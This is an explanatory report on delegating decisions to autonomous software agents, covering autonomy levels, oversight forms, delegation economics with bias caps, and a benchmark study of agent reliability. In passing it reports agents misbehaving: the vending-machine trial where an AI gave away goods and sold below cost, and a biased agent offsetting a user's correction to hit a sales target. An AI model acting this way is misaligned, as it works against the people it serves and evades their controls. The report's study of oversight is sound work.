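# Delegating decisions to autonomous software agents in government, health, law and defence

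## What it means to delegate a decision to a software agent

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as querying records, sending messages or issuing a decision. Delegating a decision to an agent means giving it a task and the authority to make some of the choices involved. Governments, health services, arbitration bodies and armed forces already use software this way for decisions about welfare benefits, prescriptions, legal disputes and the use of weapons. Delegation saves people work because they do not have to specify every step, but it also means they cannot always predict what the agent will do.

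Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on its meaning. They compare two company definitions. OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", emphasizes the result. Anthropic's emphasizes control over the process, describing systems in which large language models (programs trained on text to produce and interpret language) direct their own steps and use of tools.

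Suppose a café owner with a one-year permit for six tables on the pavement tells an agent to renew it. A fixed-rule program could copy last year's form on 1 March, change the date, pay the fee and submit it. But if the city has since split the permit into two classes, the program would file the wrong form or halt. An agent reads the new rules, picks a class and submits the form. If the portal rejects it because an insurance certificate is missing, the agent searches the owner's mail for the certificate and tries again. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome as the difference. The loop does not require a language model. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.0 of a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, counts software that chooses by deterministic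 rules among the older kinds of agent. The boundary between scripts and agents is therefore blurred, since a script with enough branches comes close to being an agent.

A tool that only advises would tell the owner which class fits her café and leave the filing to her. Its mistakes do harm only if she follows them, whereas an agent acts on its own mistakes by submitting forms and paying fees. Leaving the filing to her gives little protection if she files whatever the tool suggests.

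Her instruction also leaves a good deal open, including the permit class, the number of tables, and what to do if the fee has doubled. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard this as unavoidable because people delegate in short, under-specified sentences, and so hand over choices about how to do the task along with the task itself. An agent's discretion is the range of permissible outcomes from which it may choose.

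### User, deployer and person affected

The café owner is the user, the person or body for whom the agent acts. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into service and sets its limits, which here might be a bookkeeping firm that offers the agent to a thousand small businesses. A person affected is anyone whose rights, health, money or safety the decision affects, such as the neighbour who sleeps above the café.

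The owner wants as many tables as possible, late hours and a low fee. The bookkeeping firm wants to keep handling costs low and avoid quarrels with the city, and might set the agent to repeat last year's terms even where a better class is open to the owner. The neighbour wants the tables gone by nine, or at least a chance to object. The agent can work exactly as the firm designed it and still disappoint both the owner and the neighbour.

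Part of this difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to another party whose motives differ. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, apply it to software in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly specified objective can still lead an agent away from what its user meant. In the permit case, the firm's settings are enough to cause this divergence, even without a fault in the model.

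The roles also depend on whose agent it is. If the city runs an agent to assess applications, the city is both user and deployer, and the café owner becomes a person affected, like someone claiming a benefit from an agency that automates its decisions.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what an agent can do, autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps, and authority is what it is allowed to decide. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at ExxonMobil, compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but still needs permission. Under the paper's procedure, an organisation rates an agent's capability, then chooses a level of permitted autonomy no higher than that rating, based on risk, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. A less capable agent with a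 narrow task can therefore be given more autonomy than a more capable one.

Authority comes from an institution or a person. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a police officer, whose power of arrest does not come from skill at restraining people. Similarly, the owner's login to the city portal may let the agent renew the permit, cancel it, or transfer it to another name, even though she has authorised only the renewal. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), having a tool does not imply permission to use it, and instructions in a prompt, such as "only renew", may steer an agent without creating an enforceable limit. An example of an enforceable limit is a portal connection that rejects every cancellation request the agent makes.

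Official vocabulary can obscure the difference between what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do. IMDA offers "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for the range of actions that an agent may take. But if the café owner's agent is able to cancel and is forbidden to, it has the capability without the authority.

She can narrow the authority she gives in several ways, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) classifies for designers of access controls. She might let the agent renew only if the fee stays below 300 euros, only until 31 March, or only once she and her business partner have both agreed. She can also cap how many times one agent may pass the authority on to another. The agent has discretion over whatever these limits leave open.

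Whether an agent stayed within its authority is a separate question from whether it produced a good result. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and co-authors in which users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped the boundary they had intended, even when its output was successful. For example, an owner may object that an agent searched her private mail to get a permit, even if the permit is valid.

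In the more common sense of the word, autonomy is a matter of degree. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "autonomous" more strictly, only for agents over which nobody retains authority. It counts a self-driving car as delegated if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip. By that standard, the permit agent is not autonomous while the owner can call it off.

### Five levels of autonomy

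*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the best-known scale for that degree, sorting agents by the role left to the user. The paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice and illustrates this by keeping the model, tools and surroundings the same at every level. The permit agent would fit the scale as follows.

| Level and user's role | What the permit agent does | What the owner can still change |
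|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Explains a rule or fills in a field when she asks; she plans the renewal and submits the form | Everything |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work, collecting documents while she chooses the permit class | Any step; she can edit its work or take over |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the renewal and asks for her preferences along the way, such as the number of tables | The direction; she can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
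| 4. Approver | Chooses the class and completes the form, stopping only for obstacles such as a missing password and for consequential steps such as payment | The steps it brings to her; she can also list in advance which ones need her approval |
| 5. Observer | Renews the permit and works around obstacles without asking | Nothing along the way; she can read the log and switch the agent off |

The fourth level depends on the agent stopping for approval at the right steps. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may have trouble identifying consequential actions, and that a user who has stopped paying attention may approve anything. The agent might treat the choice of permit class as a clerical detail, and the owner could lose two tables as a result.

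AutoGov, a feature of Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, renews licences without users having to log in or remember deadlines, as Lacsina (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025*. The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI* adds that it does the paperwork and pays what the person owes. Users can set preferences and customise the automation, according to Dubai Eye's *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI public servant* (2025). Such a user is an approver rather than an observer only if those settings include a prompt before payment.

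The same level number can mean different things in different documents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels to public offices. At its level 2, an official and an agent work together on a permit assessment. At its level 5, a supervisor can intervene, whereas the original scale provides only an off-switch. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, uses a different five-level scale, based on who decides when and how the agent acts. It argues that legal liability should move from user to developer as the user's control shrinks, but warns that users who expected to escape all liability might deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly.

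The table does not cover the neighbour upstairs, because both scales measure the user's control. The owner may supervise every step of a renewal while the neighbour has no say in it.

### What someone can predict, and who

Predictability is how well a specified person can say in advance what an agent will do, what will result, or when it will fail. The same agent can be much more predictable in one of these respects than in another. The owner may have no idea whether the agent will use the portal or write to a clerk, but still be nearly sure that she will have a valid permit on 1 April, an outcome that also depends on the city. The bookkeeping firm has records of a thousand cases, so it can predict which renewals will go wrong better than any single client can. The neighbour can predict none of this if she does not know that an agent is involved.

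*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the question of failure in mathematical form. For a task i, a system s and a user u, let V stand for whether the result is good. A forecaster p̂ assigns a probability to V before the event, and a scoring rule S penalises the forecast once the actual result v is in. Unpredictability Q is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in an allowed set can reach:

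Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

The allowed set matters because a forecaster with more data or computing power may find a pattern that another misses. If an agent succeeds in 70% of renewals and fails at random in the rest, the best anyone can do is forecast 0.7 each time. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so the average penalty is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21. A second agent has the same average success rate, so that figure cannot distinguish it from the first, but it fails on every permit issued on paper and on no others. Anyone who knows this can forecast every case correctly, which reduces the penalty to zero, and the firm can send the paper permits to a human clerk.

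A low unpredictability score does not mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails every time also scores zero. Predictability differs from consistency, which is whether the agent gives the same result when someone runs the same case again.

The forecast can come from a person, a separate statistical model, or the agent itself, for instance as a confidence score attached to its work. People's feeling that they can predict the agent is a weaker guide. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 online workers what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one answered that the system would become more predictable with experience. The owner may feel the same after five smooth renewals, but those renewals are little evidence of how the agent will perform in a year when the city changes its rules.

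### Four forms of oversight

Types of oversight differ in when a person steps in and what they can still change. Under prior approval, a person must agree before an action takes effect. The owner sees the completed form and can correct the class, reduce the number of tables or decide not to file. This type of oversight lets her change the most, but it requires her attention at every renewal.

A designer can make the agent always pause for human review or let it decide when to pause. Safin and Balta call a fixed pause a checkpoint, as distinct from escalation, in which the agent itself passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. They describe a public body whose agent sorted incoming documents and emailed them to the responsible unit. At first an expert confirmed each dispatch. As accuracy improved, the designers removed the checkpoint and had the agent escalate only items on which its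 confidence fell below a threshold. The change saves labour, but it relies on the agent to predict its own failures, and an item that it misclassifies with high confidence is sent without human review.

With supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop it. The owner could halt the renewal after the agent has chosen the wrong class but before it pays. However, she has to notice the error in time, and she cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. When Mittal and colleagues questioned 73 experienced users of agents, the failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings don't measure what people actually catch, but they are a reason to doubt that watching is enough.

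In a sampling audit, a person checks a share of the decisions after the agent has made them. The bookkeeping firm might examine 50 of its 1,000 renewals. It can then change the agent's instructions for next year and correct any errors it finds, if the city still allows corrections. A sample can miss rare errors. If ten of the 1,000 renewals contain the same mistake, a random sample of 50 misses all ten about 60% of the time.

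How much a late check can repair depends on the action. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approved it. In the city's system, a pending draft is easy to discard, but undoing a final submission takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Designers can have the agent save a draft first and make final submission a separate step, so that a supervisor or auditor can correct the draft before it is submitted.

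Review on request lets a person affected by a decision have it reconsidered by someone who can change it. The café owner could use it to contest a refusal by the city, and the neighbour could use it to contest the renewal. An official who upholds the neighbour's complaint can cut the hours or revoke the permit, but cannot undo the nights of noise before the ruling. The neighbour also has to know that a decision was made. Interface warns that people harmed by an agent may not realise that one was involved, which makes it harder for them to hold its developer or deployer to account.

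## Why autonomy makes agents useful and harder to predict

The argument that a useful agent will be partly unpredictable has four steps:

1. An agent adds value when it uses information, speed or skill that its user lacks.
2. To use them, it has to act differently as cases differ.
3. A user who lacks the information cannot foresee which action a given case will produce.
4. So some unpredictability comes with the value.

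The conclusion applies only to the agent's next action, not to the result or the cases in which the agent will fail. It also does not imply that an unpredictable agent is useful. If the café owner had already read the city's new rules, she could predict which permit class her agent would pick, but she would need the agent much less.

An agent that is useful for its speed can still be easy to predict. Payroll software saves a firm days of arithmetic by doing exactly what a clerk would have done, and the clerk could predict any figure by working it out. The trade-off between usefulness and predictability is sharper when the agent has information or skills that the user lacks.

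### The delegation model

Economists study this trade-off with a model that Bengt Holmström introduced in the 1970s. As *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) explains, an agent needs discretion to use its private information, but the same discretion lets it tilt the decision in its own favour. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) starts from the simplest version of the model, which needs only a few lines of algebra.

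Suppose the café owner lets an agent order her milk each morning. She needs anything from 0 to 100 litres, with every amount equally likely. Let θ be the right order in hundreds of litres, so that θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent calculates θ from the bookings and the weather forecast, but the owner does not know it. But the dairy that supplies the agent has set it to aim too high, at θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. The owner's loss is the square of the gap between the order and θ, so an error of 20 litres is four times as bad as an error of 10.

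Without the agent, her best choice is to order 50 litres every day. Her average loss is then the mean of (θ − 1/2)² over all days, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she lets the agent order freely, it orders exactly b more than she needs every day, for a loss of b². This is better than ordering without knowing the day's need when b is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. At b = 0.3, the agent orders 30 litres too many each day and the loss is 0.09, slightly worse than having no agent.

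She can do better by capping orders at 1 − b, here 70 litres. On days when she needs less than 40 litres, the agent's target is below 70, so the cap changes nothing and she still gets 30 litres too many. On all other days the agent orders 70. That is 30 litres too many if she needs 40, right if she needs 70, and 30 too few if she needs 100.

To find the average loss, add up the two groups of days. The cap has no effect on a share 1 − 2b of days, and each of these costs b². On the rest, the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little, which adds 2b³/3. The total is

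b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

At b = 0.3 this comes to 0.09 − 0.036 = 0.054. The cap of 1 − b follows from Ball and Gao's condition that the best cap equals the order the user would choose herself if she knew only that the cap was binding. A cap of 70 litres binds when she needs between 40 and 100 litres, and the average of that range is 70.

| Bias b | Deciding blind | Free delegation | Delegation with a cap at 1 − b |
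|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 50 litres and the agent orders 50 litres every day, so she gains nothing from the agent's information.

The cap also makes the agent easier to predict. At b = 0.3, a free agent might order anything from 30 to 130 litres. With the 70-litre cap, the order lies between 30 and 70, and on 60% of days it is exactly 70. The cap never leaves her further from the right order than free delegation would. But if the agent were unbiased, the same cap would leave her short on busy days and raise her loss from zero to 0.009.

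### What the model assumes

The owner could instead ask the agent how much milk she needs and place the order herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that delegating the decision is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the user's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing control by delegating and losing information by asking, because a biased adviser's reports are unreliable.

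Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the user worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against requiring prior approval, which gives the user a veto in every case. But the expert in this model is perfectly informed, whereas people often want to approve an agent's actions because the agent may have misread the case.

The best limit depends on what the user knows about her needs. Suppose she needs 40 litres on ordinary days and 90 on market days, equally often, and the agent aims 10 litres too high. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) uses these numbers to show that the best cap, 90 litres, still produces 10 litres too many on ordinary days, an average loss of 0.005. A rule that permits only 40 or 90 removes the loss, because an agent aiming for 50 will choose 40. Jia also finds that if the user knows only her average need, the best protection against the worst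 case is to draw the cap at random and announce it before the agent chooses.

Criminal courts also rule out middle options. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of jurors who suspect murder and are sure the killing was not manslaughter, but might still convict of manslaughter as a compromise. The judge instructs them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Anesi and Seidmann treat the judge as the principal and the jury as an expert agent with limited discretion.

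A plain range or cap is still often a reasonable choice. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a permitted range is the best limit when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. According to *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, even when the owner does not know b, a single cap for every agent is best if the user is averse enough to large errors.

The model also assumes that the agent responds strategically to its limits, but some software does not. If the milk agent is miscalibrated, the owner can subtract 30 litres from every order and eliminate the loss. If the agent is pursuing a sales target and learns about the subtraction, it can add another 30 litres to compensate, whereas a cap works in both cases.

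### Useful variation and noise

So far the agent has always turned the same facts into the same order. Now suppose it makes random errors, unrelated to her needs, that average zero and have variance s². The expected loss from free delegation becomes b² + s². The errors sometimes offset the bias and sometimes worsen it, but these effects cancel on average, so the errors add only their variance. An agent with a bias of 0.1 and an s of 0.3 gives her an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is worse than deciding without the facts.

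Variation in an agent's orders does not by itself show whether the agent is useful. Over a year, an agent that orders exactly θ and one that picks a number between 0 and 100 litres by lottery have the same average order and the same spread. But the first agent's loss is zero, while the second's is 1/6, twice the loss from ordering 50 litres every day, because its orders vary independently of her needs.

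The variance of a free agent's orders is 1/12 + s². The 1/12 comes from following her needs, which is what makes the agent useful, while s² only does harm. Fixing the order at 50 litres removes both, so it is better to reduce s² while preserving the agent's response to the case. Someone setting limits may also add variance deliberately to restrain a biased agent, as in Jia's random cap. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) explains that giving the agent its ideal action without randomising avoids a loss from variance but exposes the user to a loss of b² from bias.

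The owner can measure noise by running the same day's facts through the agent several times, since only noise makes the milk order change between runs. This test cannot detect bias, which is the same every time, or responses to irrelevant features. For example, an agent that orders more milk whenever the booking sheet is in capital letters will pass the test and still waste milk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude identified and stocked the speciality drinks employees wanted, but it also gave steep discounts to employees who asked and sold novelty metal cubes below cost. The discounts, like the drinks, were a response to customers, but a poor one for a shop that was supposed to make a profit, and the machine lost money over the month.

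A second version, with improved models and another agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Good results with one group of customers were therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform with another.

### Foreseeing the result without the steps

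A user who cannot predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict the result. AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two examples in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He cannot guess Garry Kasparov's next chess move, but he expects Kasparov to beat a weaker grandmaster. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, is competent enough to get him there, and knows the city.

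Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, describes how an observer becomes less sure of an agent's exact moves and more sure of the outcome as the agent becomes more skilled. Anyone who could predict every move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a player better than themselves.

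A program can be unpredictable to its users without containing any randomness, as a reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* shows. In the comment, the reader objects that a person could work through a game-playing program's calculations on paper and get the same moves. That is true in theory, but it would take too long to be feasible, and Vinge's Principle covers only prediction without a machine's help.

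Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer is equally unsure of either program's next move but expects only Deep Blue to play well. A surprising move suggests that the observer missed something if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. Similarly, if the milk agent orders 90 litres for a quiet Tuesday, the owner needs evidence of its past competence to judge whether it is responding to a large booking or has made a mistake.

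This kind of confidence applies better to some delegated decisions than to others. Anyone can check the permit agent's result, a valid permit on 1 April. In a benefit claim, the decision is itself the result that matters to the claimant. She may trust the agency's agent to apply the law correctly and still not know whether it will pay her, unless she already knows what the law requires.

The steps an agent takes can also matter to people other than the user. A pedestrian wants to know whether a driver will stop at the crossing, and the driver's record of getting to the airport on time won't reassure her if he runs red lights to do it.

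Arbital also notes that the uncertainty may disappear in a simple, closed domain where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Renewing a permit with one class, a fixed fee and no objections is almost as simple, and an agent doing it can be both useful and predictable.

### Fixed rules and partial limits

Even an agent with no discretion can affect people in ways they do not predict. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula to calculate welfare debts, and many recipients did not expect the bills it sent. People can predict a rule's effect on them only if they know the rule and the data that officials feed into it.

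Even someone who knows the rules a system follows may be unable to predict what it will do. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times more uncertain with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks the ball hits. The ball makes no choices, and better rules would not make its path easier to predict. Small uncertainties about an agent's surroundings can grow in the same way, so restricting the agent's choices removes only part of the uncertainty about what will happen.

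Limits can still make the most important part of a decision predictable while leaving the rest to the agent. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions and has the same upward bias in both. In some cases the best rule fixes the sum of the two actions and lets the agent choose the difference. Suppose the dairy's agent orders milk and oat milk and inflates both orders by the same amount, so the owner disagrees with it about the total but not about how to split it. If she fixes the total at 100 litres, she knows how much will arrive, and the agent can still use the bookings to divide it.

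A designer can also limit what an agent knows. Information makes an agent useful, but giving a biased agent more of it does not always help the user. Anesi and Seidmann find that, at intermediate levels of bias, a user can do better with a less expert agent that cannot tell some cases apart. *Informational control and organizational design* similarly reports that restricting the precision of an expert's information and then taking its advice can work better than delegating to a perfectly informed expert.

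The opposite problem arises when obtaining information takes an agent effort. An agent that can place its usual order may never check the bookings. Ball and Gao show that the user can gain by forbidding decisions close to the one the agent would make without investigating, because this makes staying uninformed less attractive to the agent. The bookkeeping firm's permit agent, which repeats last year's terms to save handling costs, might investigate more if the owner could forbid it to repeat them automatically.

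### How much control to give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, argues that risks to people increase as users give up more control. It defines five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model first chooses between branches, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. It creates and runs new code only at the highest level.

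"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" uses "fully autonomous" only for systems that can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. A permit agent that renews permits without asking, but can use only functions its developers wrote, is not fully autonomous by this definition. An argument against full autonomy in this sense therefore does not apply to every agent that acts without a person's approval.

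Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from sources such as product pages, industry surveys and news articles. They grouped the claims under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy would affect each. Their main concern is safety, because actions that seem harmless individually can combine to cause harm. They also argue that developers can stop an agent from communicating with third parties while they control the code it can access, but may fail to foresee breaches once the agent writes its own code.

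This supports the view that the risks rise with autonomy, but does not measure how quickly. The authors also expect greater autonomy to bring some benefits, such as more assistance and, if the system is accurate, greater efficiency. They note that hunger and lack of sleep do not affect software, but that language models can still treat similar cases inconsistently. They add that treating everyone the same can disadvantage people who need more help.

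Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could counterbalance human error, or that highly general AI would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that they find no clear benefit in giving up all human control and that people should always keep some. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by checking separate warning systems against each other.

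The milk example supports keeping some control. At b = 0.3, the owner does worst with a free agent and best with a capped one. But keeping full control still gives her a loss of 0.083, which a list of the risks that agents create would omit. For a public body, the losses from withholding autonomy include delay, cases nobody gets to, and mistakes by its own officials.

Suppose 1,000 benefit claims arrive each week at an office whose staff can review 500. The agent gets 4% of claims wrong on its own, and review by an official reduces that to 2%. If an official must approve every decision, the office issues 500 decisions a week, 10 of them wrong, and after ten weeks 5,000 people are waiting. If the agent decides every claim alone, nobody waits, but 40 people a week get a wrong decision. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision does compared with a long wait, and on how easily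 a claimant can get an error corrected.

Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems, and the office could adopt one by having staff review some claims and letting the agent decide the rest. If staff choose 500 claims at random, about 30 people a week get a wrong decision. If they can predict where the agent will fail well enough to choose 500 claims that contain 30 of its 40 errors, review corrects 15 of those and the number of wrong decisions falls to 25, with nobody waiting.

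Partial review may save little work when an agent is weak. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) includes a calculation for an agent that is right 55% of the time and reviewers who catch 65% of the errors in the output they check. The reviewers have to check at least 85% of the output to make 80% of the final output correct. The study is theoretical work by an independent researcher, tested mostly on synthetic simulations.

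Review can also hide how weak an agent is. In another of Azevedo's examples, the agent is right about 67% of the time and corrections remove 70% of its errors, so about 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the agent no longer needs review. Azevedo recommends recording the agent's results before correction and using them to decide how much authority to give it.

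## How predictable current agents are when measured

Recording an agent's results before correction, as Azevedo advises, gives a success rate. That rate does not show whether the agent would get the same case right again, whether its result depends on how the request is worded, or whether it gives any warning before it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these properties separately for 15 language models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026.

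The Princeton University team built an agent around each model and ran it on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions with short factual answers, which the agent finds by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. A GAIA attempt succeeds if the agent's answer matches the stored answer, and a τ-bench attempt succeeds if the airline's database is in the right state at the end. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. Each task accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's τ-bench score.

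### Repeated runs, rewordings and faults

To measure consistency, the team gave each agent every task five times without changing anything. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the provider's servers. The team warns that a deployer may need a higher temperature for the best accuracy, in which case their figures could overestimate reliability.

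For the rewording test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals but all the original information. The score is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. A similar test changed the format of the data, rewriting a departure time of 14:00 as 2:00 PM and renaming database fields.

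The fault test interfered with one in five of the agent's tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and limits on the number of requests. But in the paper's pseudocode, the testing program itself then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering at least one fault. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with an unreliable records system.

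### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that handles the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice. For each task, they calculate outcome consistency as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all tasks. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 in the refund example and the score is 0.04. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, and one that it always solves or always fails scores 1.

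A task that the agent solves 90% of the time scores 0.64. A score this low is reasonable for someone who needs the agent to succeed ten times in a row, because the chance of that is only about 35% (0.9^10).

Five runs also tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is. If it succeeds half the time at random, its long-run score is 0, but five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes split four to one or five to nil, so its expected score is 0.20. More generally, five runs add 4p(1 − p)/5 to the expected score. According to the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team chose to describe the runs they observed instead of estimating the long-run rate. The dashboard also corrects an error in the preprint, which gave a task 0 whenever its runs disagreed at all. A task with four successes in five now scores 0.36, so consistency figures quoted from the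 preprint are out of date.

A consistent agent can still perform poorly. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, as high as any model in the study, because it kept failing the same questions. The formula also counts only success or failure. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question scores a perfect 1, even though a benefit claimant assessed by such an agent could get a different award on every run.

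### Calibration and discrimination

To measure "predictability", this study has an agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, then compares that rating with whether the agent succeeded. This is narrower than a user's ability to foresee what an agent will do. The rating could help a clerk decide which completed forms to check, but it comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already sent, and it does not help a claimant foresee a decision.

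Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

Suppose two permit agents each complete ten renewals and get seven right. Agent A always reports 70% confidence. Agent B reports 95% on the seven it gets right and 85% on the three it gets wrong.

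| Score (1 is best) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Overall, from the Brier score | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate among cases with similar confidence. For B, the gap is 0.05 on seven cases and 0.85 on three, which averages 0.29 and gives a score of 0.71. The discrimination score is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Ties count as half, so A gets 0.50, the same as guessing.

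B is overconfident but more useful to the bookkeeping firm. If past cases show that B's confidence is below 90% when it makes mistakes, the firm can send forms rated below 90% to a clerk and catch all three errors. A's ratings give the firm no way to choose which forms to check. The study's overall predictability score uses only the Brier score, on which the two agents are almost equal, so a deployer planning to rely on escalation should check discrimination separately.

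### Where newer models improved

Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%. Their overall reliability, the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest on both measures. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. But the two ranges are hard to compare, because an agent can fail nearly every task and still score well on consistency.

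The separate measures are more informative. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) with GPT-5.5 (April 2026), using the dashboard pages *Benchmark: GAIA*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
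| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Changed data formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Injected faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. More than half of the rise in overall reliability came from the fault test. The Princeton team's summary is less favourable to GPT-5.5. It describes both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The choice of predecessor may explain the difference, because the table uses GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning before it answers, and the team also tested a version with it.

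The agents' choice of steps also varied. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions from run to run, but only 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. This makes it harder for an auditor to predict from one log what the agent will do next time, even when every run reaches the right result. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

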